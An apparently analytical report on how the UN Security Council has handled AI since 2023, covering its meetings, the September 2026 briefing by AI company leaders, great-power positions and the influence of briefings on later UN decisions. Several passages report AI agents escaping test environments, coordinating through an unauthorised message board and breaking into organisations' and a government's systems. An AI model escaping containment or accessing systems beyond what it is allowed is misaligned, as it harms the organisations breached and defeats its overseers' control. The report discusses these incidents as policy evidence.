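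The Council can fail to agree even on a mild text. After chairing a debate on cybersecurity in June 2021, Estonia drafted a presidential statement and showed it to the other members one by one. According to Security Council Report, they generally supported its aims but disagreed over how international law applies to what states do in computer networks, and some feared that the Council would interfere with talks in the General Assembly. Estonia dropped the draft. A text on AI would face both objections and the newer American opposition to global governance of AI.

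Four members therefore issued their own statement on AI, which Slovenia published jointly with Denmark, France and Greece on 31 December 2025, the last day of its term. They said that the use of AI must comply with international law and promised to keep its implications under consideration. The Stimson Center notes that the four took no position on how to govern AI, and thinks this allows interested members to monitor its effects on security without arguing about jurisdiction. That is a sensible way around the dispute, but the statement doesn't bind anyone else, and the terms of Denmark and Greece end in December 2026.

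On 11 September 2026, twenty-five years after the attacks on New York and Washington, Security Council members were due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. The negotiations had reportedly been tense, partly because of new wording on technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), a page republished from UN News. Every member can condemn terrorists' use of AI without restricting itself, so if members struggle to agree on a few phrases about technology in a text against terrorism, a general resolution on AI has poor prospects.

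### More frequent discussion

The change is clearest in the number of meetings. Apart from the two sessions with Clark, Zeng, LeCun and Li, Council members have held at least six on AI or on technology more broadly since July 2023:

| Date | Convener or presidency | Format | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Albania and the United Arab Emirates | Arria-formula meeting | AI's effect on hate speech and disinformation |
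| April 2025 | Greece, with France, South Korea and several states outside the Council | Arria-formula meeting | Safe and trustworthy AI for peace and security |
| 24 September 2025 | South Korea | Open debate | AI and international peace and security |
| 2 September 2026 | French presidency | Informal interactive dialogue | Uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts |
| 23 September 2026 | France | High-level briefing | Risks of frontier AI |
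| 24 November 2026 | Latvian presidency | Open debate | Resolving conflicts amid rapid technological change |

Three of the six meetings took place within three months of each other in 2026. Neither Arria-formula meetings nor informal interactive dialogues, which are private discussions between members and invited guests, can produce a Council decision. Both mostly help diplomats learn. The Council also favors informal meetings for technology in general. Security Council Report counted 23 meetings on technology between late 2016 and the end of 2025, and nearly two-thirds used the Arria formula, partly because the subject was politically sensitive.

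South Korea held the Security Council's first open debate on AI in September 2025. President Lee Jae Myung chaired it as the main event of his country's Council presidency, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The briefers were Guterres, Yoshua Bengio and Yejin Choi. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, had shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun but was far more worried about AI. Choi worked at the same Stanford institute as Li.

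Speakers raised so many subjects that the Stimson Center wondered which parts of AI the Council should address. The subjects included autonomous weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation, health systems and food shortages. Guyana and Somalia warned of "digital colonialism", and Algeria did not want Africa to become a "lab rat" for testing technology. Slovenia made one of the few proposals that would have changed the Council's routine, suggesting regular briefings on how AI affects international security and the items already on the agenda. These would have given AI something like a reporting cycle without the quarrel over a new agenda item.

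The debate also showed that the United States had reversed its position. In December 2024 Antony Blinken had wanted the Council to help set norms on AI and eventually enforce them. Nine months later, under President Trump, the American representative rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Russia still thought the Council would duplicate work done elsewhere. So by the autumn of 2025 two permanent members opposed a larger role for the Council, and either could veto a resolution.

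### Why France called in the AI companies

France, which held the presidency in September 2026, convened a ministerial meeting on the 23rd, during the General Assembly's busiest week. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, repeats Security Council Report's description of it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Zeng had spoken about such risks in 2023, but the discussion then was broader because Britain had also asked members about mine clearance, ceasefires and economic benefits.

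*Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026) presents an article in which Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, gave his reasons for the meeting. He cited incidents that summer in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems. Barrot pointed out that both companies had promised to secure their models better, and added that it would be naive to think governments knew about every incident. He did not trace the meeting to the Council's earlier briefings, and the incidents alone seem enough to explain it.

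France also needed a legal reason for the Council to take up the subject. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), it argued that AI gives more people access to expertise in biology, chemistry and cyberattacks that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. This is a good argument about people who misuse AI, but it fits the summer's incidents less well because nobody had told the agents to attack those systems. France could have added that a government may mistake an attack by an uncontrolled agent for an attack by a foreign state. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia and the United States are close allies, but a similar discovery by Russia or China could have caused a serious crisis.

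The Council can only invite briefers, although Barrot wrote that he had decided to summon the companies' leaders. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, came to New York, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, spoke by video. A parliamentary committee can often compel witnesses to appear and answer questions, but these executives took part voluntarily and could choose what to talk about.

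### What the four briefers asked for

Bengio spoke first and made the most demanding proposals. He was by then co-chair of the UN's new scientific panel on AI, so this time the Council heard from a researcher with a UN mandate to assess the evidence. In the published text, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he calls for developers to prove to independent experts that a system is safe to train, and then that it is safe to release. He wanted governments to license frontier AI as they license medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants. Clark had asked governments in 2023 to test AI but had not mentioned a power to stop a release, which licensing would give them.

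He also wanted compulsory liability insurance. Insurers would presumably charge more for riskier systems, which would give developers a reason to make them safer before anyone was harmed. This could work well for break-ins and other limited damage. It is less suited to the catastrophes Bengio fears most, because insurers have no past cases to base a price on and could not pay for a disaster that killed millions. Nuclear energy, one of his models, has a similar problem, and many governments limit what operators must pay and cover part of the remaining damage.

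Bengio rejected the companies' excuse that competition forces them to hurry. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said, but he added that nobody should count on it. His argument for regulation therefore does not depend on whether the companies are sincere. A rule that binds their rivals helps them if they want to slow down, and the public needs the rule even more if they don't.

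The executives agreed with a surprising amount of this. Altman said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align and monitor them and keep them safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). That is close to Bengio's burden of proof. The important difference is that Bengio wanted independent experts, backed by a licensing system, to judge the evidence, while in Xinhua's account Altman asked for common standards without saying who would judge. Altman also wanted secure channels through which governments, technical experts and critical infrastructure operators could warn each other of new vulnerabilities.

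Amodei told the Council that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", as BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports. In 2023 only Zeng had spoken of extinction, and Amodei's colleague Clark had described more limited dangers. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common standards for testing models, and systems that would let states assess frontier AI and verify each other's commitments. Clark had wanted governments to be able to check what companies told them. Amodei extended this to governments checking one another, which is much harder because a state may regard its best models as military secrets.

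Delangue's company had been a victim of the July attack by an AI agent. He asked for the compulsory sharing of full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent has done, so that others could learn how to defend themselves. He thought the worst danger was an "asymmetry" in which a few companies and countries have powerful AI and everyone else does not. He recommended open-source tools as a remedy and warned against frightening people with images from science fiction. Even after the attack, his advice was close to what LeCun had told the Council in 2024.

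All four wanted better reporting of AI incidents. This was probably their most practical request, because states can agree on what counts as an incident and whom to tell without first agreeing on how dangerous AI will become. A reporting system would also help with Barrot's worry about hidden incidents if companies had to use it. The Council could encourage such a system, but unless it imposed the reporting duty by a binding resolution, governments would have to write that duty into their own laws.

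### How the United States, China and Russia replied

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. 尚 and 谭 (2026) report in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* that he also said fast progress at the frontier was no reason to press the pause button. In their Chinese rendering, he used almost the same image as China's ambassador in 2023, who had wanted humankind to be able to press a pause button at critical moments. The two governments could in principle agree on a pause button, since having one would not require anyone to pause now. But Kratsios plainly did not want to give an international body access to it.

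Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that humans must control AI but thought each state should decide on the controls for itself. He wanted any international dialogue to be inclusive, based on consensus and conducted between governments. Limiting it to governments would leave little room for company executives like those who had just spoken. The United States was closer to Russia than to its European allies on who should make the rules, though for different reasons. Kratsios did not want to slow American companies down, while Russia has long objected to other countries imposing their norms.

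China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked countries to cooperate and to give weight to both development and security. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summarises his position as a call for shared global governance. This was consistent with his December 2024 speech, in which he wanted the UN to become the main channel for governing AI.

France and Britain had moved further. In 2023 France's ambassador had given the Council no particular task on AI, and no member had expressly endorsed Guterres's proposal for a new UN entity. Barrot now wanted a global mechanism for governing AI, and he said that developers should not increase AI's capabilities faster than people learn to understand, evaluate and control it. Britain had offered four general principles in 2023. Its foreign secretary now said that countries would enjoy AI's great benefits only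 once regulation was in place.

The permanent members replied to the substance more directly than they had in 2023 or 2024, when almost nobody engaged with the briefers' proposals. But whether to slow down AI was already a major public controversy by September 2026, and governments arrived with positions on it, so their replies do not show that the briefers had become more persuasive. The Council does not appear to have adopted anything. Barrot nevertheless called the meeting the first step in an international effort at regulation that would take time but was "irreversible". The American reversal between 2024 and 2025 is a good reason to doubt that the effort cannot be reversed.

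### The expert group and Zeng's proposal

The Council never set up Zeng's working group as a formal body. But a new informal expert group on technology, peace and security first met on 18 November 2026, according to *Security Council LIVE* (2026), another UN News page, which Global Issues published six days later.

UN News did not connect the group with Zeng. Zeng may have had the idea first, but a detailed recommendation from Security Council Report, an organisation that diplomats read every day, probably did more to bring the group about. In March 2026 it recommended an "Informal Expert Group on Technology, Peace and Security" to keep members' attention on the subject and bring it into existing agenda items. The new group has the same name and appeared less than eight months later.

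The new group may also differ from what Zeng had in mind. He hoped that technical experts would agree more easily than diplomats. In the Council's other informal expert groups, the experts are mostly diplomats who follow the subject for their missions and invite specialists to inform them. Such a group can ask follow-up questions, which a formal briefing hardly allows. It cannot make decisions for the Council, and its work may lapse if the members who care about it leave. But willing members can start an informal group without everyone's consent, which probably explains why this one could begin despite the disagreement among the permanent members.

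The Council's open debate on 24 November was about new technology in war more generally. Guterres told members that they had a "special duty" to stop competition over technology from destabilising peace, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He called for common baselines for frontier AI, common methods to evaluate and verify its risks, and independent oversight. Altman and Amodei had made similar requests two months earlier. Guterres also wanted AI companies to answer for their products as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology do, the same three examples Bengio had used.

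The resemblance suggests that the September briefings may have influenced Guterres, although the comparisons are fairly obvious. It is more revealing that he reminded the Council of its special duty but left the rules to the larger General Assembly, pointing to its scientific panel and new global dialogue on AI. He also repeated his call for a treaty on autonomous weapons, a week after about 100 countries had failed in Geneva to start negotiations on one.

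### When AI would count as a threat to peace

Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Council decides whether a situation threatens or breaches the peace, or amounts to aggression. If it finds that one does, it can impose sanctions or authorise force under Chapter VII. Without that finding, it can still make recommendations and, under Article 34, investigate any situation that could cause friction between states. This would easily cover an AI agent that broke into a foreign government's computers.

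The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so the Council has wide freedom to decide what counts as one. That decision is political, and it can cover a general danger as well as a particular country. In its 2004 resolution on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, the Council treated the spread of such weapons as a threat in itself. The resolution already applies to a terrorist group that designs a virus with the help of AI, but it sets no rules for AI companies. The Council could build on it by requiring states to make developers guard against this use, which would achieve part of the narrow agreement Amodei wanted.

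States have been reluctant to use Article 39 for technology. Security Council Report examined letters in which governments complained of cyberattacks and found that few invoked the article. Albania broke off relations with Iran in 2022 after a heavy attack on its government's computer systems, but it did not call the attack a use of force or an armed attack. Governments may fear that stronger words would oblige them to retaliate, or they may lack proof of who was responsible. AI makes responsibility harder to prove. If an AI agent attacks a hospital abroad, investigators may have to decide whether a government ordered the attack, a criminal misused the agent or its developer lost control of it.

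In *Aware but Unwired*, the NYU Center on International Cooperation counts the uncertainty about Article 39 among five gaps between the Council and the technology it discusses. The table lists these gaps alongside the remedies that the Center and Security Council Report propose.

| Gap | NYU Center's remedy | Related remedy from Security Council Report |
|---|---|---|
| The Council lacks regular access to technical expertise | Recurring briefings on AI | An informal expert group |
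| Members do not consistently consider AI in particular conflicts | Include AI risks in the analysis of each country | A guide to wording the Council has already agreed |
| Responsibility for harm involving AI is hard to establish | Use existing expert bodies more to monitor violations | Raise major incidents through existing working methods if formal discussion proves difficult |
| It is unclear when AI creates a threat to peace | Clarify how AI relates to Article 39 | None specific to AI |
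| The Council lags behind the rest of the UN in using AI | Use AI more in prevention and peacekeeping, with safeguards | None directly equivalent |

Both organisations want the Council to adapt what it already has. The NYU Center thinks the permanent members are no closer to agreeing on a new agenda item than on a dedicated body. It thinks the Council already has most of the mechanisms it needs but lacks the political will to adjust them. Security Council Report also suggests that members make voluntary commitments to keep returning to the subject, and that the Council exchange information more regularly with the General Assembly's permanent forum on cybersecurity.

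These proposals are realistic, but the easiest ones would do the least about the dangers the briefers described. The NYU Center expects less resistance to using AI for early warning and peacekeeping than to regulating military AI, and it is surely right, since Council members had already agreed most readily on such uses in 2023. A tool that warns of a massacre could save many lives, but it would not help anyone control a frontier model.

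Clarifying Article 39 would be more valuable, as long as the clarification is not too general. A declaration that AI threatens peace would cover hospital software along with weapons and give governments no guidance. Members could more usefully agree in advance on a few circumstances that would justify an urgent meeting, such as an AI agent entering the control systems of a nuclear power station. They could do this informally, perhaps in the new expert group. A permanent member could still veto sanctions afterwards, but it could not block the meeting on its own, because the vote to hold one is procedural.

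### Whether more meetings amount to progress

The best evidence that repetition helps comes from cybersecurity. Security Council Report compared the Council's open debates on the subject in 2021 and 2024. In 2021, speakers mostly restated positions from the General Assembly. By 2024, they were discussing specific threats, such as ransomware attacks on hospitals, and their effects on sanctions, peacekeeping and the protection of civilians. Discussion of AI seems to be following a similar course, from broad questions in 2023 to particular incidents in 2026, though the incidents themselves may explain most of that change.

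The NYU Center on International Cooperation goes further, arguing that repeated debates help form customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states consistently follow them and believe the law requires them to. When governments keep endorsing human control of weapons in the Council, the General Assembly and elsewhere, they make the opposite position harder to defend and may eventually write the principle into a treaty.

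Speeches can show what states believe the law is, but customary law also depends on what states do. Guterres told the Council in November 2026 that wars had become proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting. If armed forces leave more and more of the targeting decision to machines while their diplomats praise human control, their conduct will weaken the rule that the speeches support. Speeches do even less to build customary law on frontier AI, since the United States now openly rejects global governance and Russia wants each state to set its own controls.

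The opposite worry is that meetings let governments appear to act, since a minister can describe AI as an urgent danger without promising anything. The Council's record since July 2023 gives this view some support. In more than three years it has produced one general statement on science and an informal group, and each presidency has largely started again with new questions. Slovenia's proposal for regular briefings, for instance, came up in 2025, and the NYU Center was still recommending much the same thing a year later.

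The meetings probably did not take the place of stronger action, because a strong resolution on AI has had little chance at any time in this period. Russia has objected from the start, and the United States has been opposed since 2025. Without the meetings, the Council would most likely have done nothing about AI, and diplomats would have been less prepared for the incidents of 2026. The meetings have probably done some good and little harm. They would be more useful if members began each one by reporting what they had done about the proposals made at the last.

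## Whether the briefings influenced decisions outside the Council

Since July 2023, governments and the UN have made many decisions about AI outside the Security Council, and several resemble something a briefer recommended. The resemblance proves little by itself, because ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject, and almost any decision about AI in the next three years followed both a briefing and thousands of newspaper articles.

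### Three tests of influence

Three questions help to separate influence from coincidence: whether the decision was already planned before the briefing, whether its text or its sponsors refer to the Council session, and whether it includes something that only a briefer had proposed.

A good speech can still change the content or timing of a decision that officials have already planned. Sponsors often don't say where they found an idea, and diplomats prefer to cite texts that governments have agreed on, so a missing citation is weaker evidence against influence than an acknowledgement would be for it. Originality is the hardest test to pass, because Clark, Zeng, LeCun and Li mostly presented ideas that other experts shared. An unusual detail from a briefing that reappeared in a decision would therefore be much better evidence of influence than a general call for safe AI.

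The meetings could also have had an effect even if a briefing such as Clark's did not, for example by giving Guterres an audience or Britain some publicity. LeCun and Li spoke on 19 December 2024, too late to have caused most of the decisions below.

| Decision | Date and vote | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| British AI Safety Summit | 1–2 November 2023; 28 countries and the EU endorsed a declaration | Seoul, Paris and New Delhi have hosted further summits |
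| Secretary-General's advisory body on AI | Launched in October 2023 | Finished with its final report in September 2024 |
| General Assembly resolution 78/265 (US-led) | 21 March 2024, by consensus | Not binding; the United States now rejects global governance of AI |
| General Assembly resolution 78/311 (China-led) | 1 July 2024, by consensus | Not binding; China and Zambia formed a group of states to promote its aims |
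| Global Digital Compact | 22 September 2024, without a vote | Produced the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue |
| Scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI Governance | General Assembly agreement in August 2025 | The panel publishes briefs; the Dialogue has a session planned for 2027 |
| Resolution 79/239 on military AI | December 2024; 165 to 2 in committee, with 6 abstentions | Led to a UN report in 2025 and plans for informal exchanges in 2026 |
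| Biden–Xi affirmation on nuclear weapons | November 2024 | A political pledge, not a treaty |
| Talks on lethal autonomous weapons | New mandate on 21 November 2026, by consensus | No treaty negotiations; experts will draft a text in 2027 and 2028 |

### The British summit

Sunak announced the AI Safety Summit in June 2023, a month before the Council met, so the briefings did not prompt the decision to hold it. Cleverly used the Council meeting to advertise the summit. If either event influenced the other, the summit probably gave Britain a reason to bring AI to the Council.

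Clark's argument for testing looks like a more promising example of influence, because it may have strengthened the case for the testing institute that Britain launched at the summit. But in the UN Security Council's verbatim record, Clark describes testing as already part of the plans for the "upcoming" summit. His company, Anthropic, also had a much more direct way to reach British ministers than a speech to the Council. In June, Sunak had announced that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would give Britain early access to their models for safety research.

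### From the advisory body to a working panel

The advisory board on AI is the most promising case of influence outside the Council, because Guterres told the Council on 18 July 2023 that he was convening it. But he announced it before Clark or Zeng had spoken, and the idea was several years old.

At the same meeting, Omran Sharaf of the United Arab Emirates recalled that five years earlier his country and Switzerland had proposed a group to consider AI's opportunities and threats. Guterres responded by creating a panel on digital cooperation. In 2020 he published a roadmap for carrying out the panel's ideas, and CADE's *UN Secretary-General to establish AI advisory body* reports that he already intended to set up an advisory board on AI. The board was to include governments, companies, universities and civil society groups.

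The plan reappeared in a United Nations policy brief on the proposed Global Digital Compact, published in spring 2023. The brief recommended an advisory body that would meet regularly, compare national and industry rules, and suggest options for international standards. According to Lederer (2023), Guterres told journalists on 12 June that he would appoint the board in September. He launched it in late October, so the Council meeting does not seem to have hurried him.

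Guterres's reasons for urgency also predate the meeting. In *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*, Guterres (2023) said that the loudest alarm over generative AI came from the developers who designed it, and that these experts had declared AI an existential threat comparable to nuclear war. He was probably referring to that spring's statement on extinction risk from AI. Zeng had signed it, so he may have slightly influenced Guterres before speaking to the Council.

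According to IISD, the body's members served in a personal capacity. In *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*, Guterres gave the body until the end of 2023 to make preliminary recommendations on international governance, on risks, and on uses of AI for development. The recommendations would feed into negotiations on the Compact. In these October remarks, he said he would not enter into "doomsday scenarios" and spoke instead about disinformation, discrimination, surveillance and threats to democracy. He gave no sign that Zeng's July warning about extinction had influenced him.

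Guterres said that expertise in AI was concentrated in "a handful of companies and countries", which is a little like what Clark said. But Guterres was mostly worried that poorer countries would fall further behind, while Clark was worried that governments could not check what companies told them. Guterres had also told the Council about the private sector's unusual role before Clark spoke.

In its final report of September 2024, the body recommended a scientific panel, a policy dialogue among governments, a global fund and a network to help countries build their own expertise. It did not yet recommend a powerful agency, but according to Security Council Report, it left open the possibility that states might need an institution to monitor AI, verify compliance and enforce rules if the risks became more serious. Mozambique had taken a similar position in July 2023, when it made a treaty conditional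 on credible evidence of existential risk. Many cautious people would reach such a compromise independently, so the similarity is weak evidence that the body borrowed it.

World leaders adopted the Compact the same month, accepting the panel and the dialogue, and the General Assembly agreed on the details nearly a year later. The Global Dialogue opened on 25 September 2025, the day after South Korea's debate in the Security Council. Klare (2025), in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, reports that delegates discussed economic growth, medicine, energy, misinformation and human rights, but not military AI. They planned further sessions for 2026 and 2027.

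According to the Center on International Cooperation, the panel described in September 2026, as the General Assembly's annual session opened, how AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face. Governments could therefore read an account of the incident from their own scientific body instead of relying on OpenAI's.

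The UN's panel partly resembles the working group of experts that Zeng proposed, but Guterres had named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a possible model earlier in the same meeting. The UN's panel also serves all member states, whereas Zeng wanted a group to help the Council make decisions on peace and security. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of a Swedish peace research institute, treats the panel as part of the response to civilian AI.

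None of the four recommendations that Security Council Report describes would give governments the ability to test frontier models, which was Clark's main proposal. A network for building expertise might eventually help them do so, though that is a generous reading.

LeCun and Li briefed the Council too late to shape the Compact, and the UN's 2023 policy brief had already proposed part of what they asked for. The brief urged governments to launch "a global collaborative research and development effort" with industry to make AI safe and fair. It also suggested pooling data, expertise and computing infrastructure across borders to work on the UN's development goals. Li's proposal for a research institute and LeCun's for a shared model were more specific, but if a government built either one, it could have taken the basic idea from the brief.

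Guterres came closest to acknowledging the first session when he returned to the Council in December 2024. According to the Council's record, he began his history of AI governance with the calls he had welcomed in July 2023 for a new UN entity. He did not mention Clark or Zeng, and he credited his advisory body and its "extensive global consultations" with laying the foundation for the Compact.

The most concrete link is Zeng, who joined the advisory body three months after his briefing. He could have argued there, at much greater length, for the views he had given the Council. The briefing may have helped him get the seat, but his other posts on AI ethics made him an obvious candidate anyway. Li was already on Guterres's scientific advisory board when she briefed the Council. The UN seems to draw on the same small group of well-known researchers for its boards and its briefings, so it is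 very difficult to tell whether a briefing led to a board seat or the reverse.

### The General Assembly's resolutions on AI

In March 2024, eight months after Clark and Zeng spoke, the General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI, which the United States had proposed. The title, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development*, shows that its subject was far from the Council's work, and the text excludes military AI. The resolution encourages countries to test AI systems for risks before deployment, as Clark had recommended. But the American government had already included testing in its own guidelines, as Clark told the Council, so its diplomats did not need to learn about it from him.

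Antony Blinken, whose country sponsored the resolution, described it to the Council in December 2024 as part of an American effort that also included promises from AI companies and a code of conduct from the Group of Seven. He didn't trace any of these measures to the 2023 meeting either.

China's resolution, on helping countries build their capacity to use AI, followed in July 2024. Zhang Jun had asked for equal access for developing countries in his July 2023 speech, so the policy was evidently in place by then. Zeng had also said that no one should be left behind, but that phrase is very common at the UN. Li's call for fair access came five months after the resolution.

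Competition between their sponsors explains the two resolutions better than the briefings do. The United States and Morocco formed a group of interested states after the American resolution, and China and Zambia formed another after the Chinese one. The United States and China supported each other's texts, but each also wanted developing countries to see it as their partner on AI.

The Council session might still have encouraged the United States or China to act sooner. It showed both governments how much others cared about access to AI, but Brazil, Ghana and Mozambique deserve more credit for that than the briefers do.

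### Military AI

The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 a few days after LeCun and Li briefed the Council, but this timing does not show that the briefing influenced the resolution. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, had already approved the text that autumn, and Guterres told the Council during the meeting that the final decision was coming.

The Netherlands and South Korea led the resolution. They had hosted summits on the responsible military use of AI in The Hague in February 2023 and in Seoul in September 2024, so the initiative was under way five months before Clark and Zeng briefed the Council. The resolution affirms that international law applies to military AI and stresses responsible use that keeps people at the centre. Every Council member except Russia voted for it in the committee. Russia said the resolution could fragment existing talks and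 objected to letting regional initiatives set the terms for other countries.

Bruun and colleagues also note that in 2025 the Secretary-General published his first report on AI in the military domain, and the General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges on the subject in 2026. They list the Security Council, alongside the General Assembly and the summits, among the places where governments have paid more attention to military AI since 2023. The listing is reasonable, but it makes the Council one participant in a wider trend. They also found that many of the discussions in 2025 were still about terminology and the main concerns, and not yet about concrete remedies.

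### The 2026 deadline for autonomous weapons

Guterres gave the Council a 2026 deadline for new rules on autonomous weapons and repeated it in December 2024, but governments have missed it.

The talks in Geneva long predate the briefings. In November 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons asked a group of government experts to work out the elements of a possible instrument by 2026. The date matches Guterres's deadline, but it also matches the convention's next review conference. Review conferences take place roughly every five years.

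The experts made some progress, and by 2025 most states supported the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which came from the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands. Under this wording, a missile-defence system on a ship at sea may need less supervision than a drone over a city. Austria and Pakistan thought existing law already requires such control, while the United States regarded it only as useful guidance on how to obey the law. The phrase does not mention cognitive overload, which was Zeng's more distinctive point.

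States also disagreed about which weapons to discuss. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal", while most others wanted to drop it because a rule limited to lethal weapons might not cover a machine that injures people or destroys property. States were also divided over whether a weapon must identify, select and attack targets by itself to count as autonomous, or only select and attack them. These definitions matter because a government can avoid restrictions on a weapon by keeping it outside the definition.

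The General Assembly held two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, with 96 states taking part, and adopted its third resolution on the subject in December. Discussion in New York can cover police use and terrorism as well as war, and the General Assembly can decide by majority vote. Even so, most states preferred to work through the Geneva convention for the time being.

That preference gave Russia and the United States great power over the outcome, because the convention's parties decide by consensus. At the review conference in November 2026, a clear majority at first supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened over the last two days. The "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. Under the draft at about two in the morning on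 Saturday, states would still "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to all three terms, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

Experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting a text, and only afterwards will governments decide whether it should bind them. The conference's Swiss president called this a "significant step forward", according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The president's view has some merit, since a good draft would speed up later negotiations, but Russia or the United States can block those negotiations as well.

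Campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules. That majority could take the subject to the General Assembly or write a treaty outside the UN, as governments did with landmines and cluster munitions. The main military powers would probably not join such a treaty at first, but it could still put pressure on them.

Both states that Løvold blames for the result are permanent members of the Council and had twice heard Guterres explain his deadline there. His appeals evidently did not change their positions, and a researcher's five-minute briefing is unlikely to have done more.

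### Human control of nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Of the decisions discussed here, this one most closely matches a briefer's words. Zeng had asked for it in his briefing sixteen months earlier.

However, Guterres had urged governments to accept the same principle a few minutes before Zeng spoke, and the United States had committed to it in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. In 2024 China affirmed it too. Zeng advises the Chinese government, so he may have also argued for the principle in Beijing. If so, his official posts probably gave him more influence than his appearance in New York did. When Fu Cong and Blinken cited the affirmation in the Council, neither connected it with the 2023 meeting.

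The pledge is valuable because an AI error in a nuclear crisis could be impossible to correct. But it does not specify how either country would prove compliance, and it does not cover AI systems that advise a president. A leader with ten minutes to decide might simply follow a machine's warning. Britain, France and Russia are not part of the pledge. The United States and China have since reached another narrow agreement, on AI incidents, which the Center on International Cooperation lists among the developments of September 2026. The incidents of that summer are a more obvious reason for that agreement than anything the briefers said.

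### Why so many governments now talk about AI

The briefings might have had a less direct effect by making governments take AI seriously. Attention to AI has certainly grown. At the end of the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said that 128 of 194 delegations had raised AI, compared with five in 2022. More delegations mentioned AI than climate change or human rights, according to *第81届联合国大会一般性辩论闭幕*, a report from the Chinese news agency Xinhua (Shang, 2026).

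This count measures only how many delegations raised the subject, so a president who devotes a whole speech to AI counts the same as one who mentions it in a list of global problems. Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026) still found that "peace" stood out more than any other word in the debate.

The comparison also cannot separate the Council's influence from ChatGPT's. The earlier debate took place in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and ten months before the Council's first meeting on AI. ChatGPT is by far the more likely cause of any increase. Heads of government could try it themselves, and voters, companies and schools, few of whom would have watched a Council briefing, were soon asking what governments would do about it.

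More recent events explain why AI was so prominent in 2026. The scientific panel's account of the Hugging Face attack appeared days after Guterres had named runaway AI, the climate crisis and inequality as existential threats. Australia's disclosure about its health database followed on the second day of the debate, and by then even a leader who had planned to ignore AI would have found it difficult.

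Yearly counts of mentions of AI would allow a better test. A jump in September 2023 would not show whether the cause was the Council's July meeting or ChatGPT, but the counts could be used to compare the ten elected members that heard Clark and Zeng with similar countries that were not on the Council. If the briefings raised awareness, the leaders of Ghana and Ecuador should have begun to talk about AI sooner, or in more detail, than leaders of neighbouring states. The comparison would need some care, because governments that win a Council seat tend to pay more attention to international security already.
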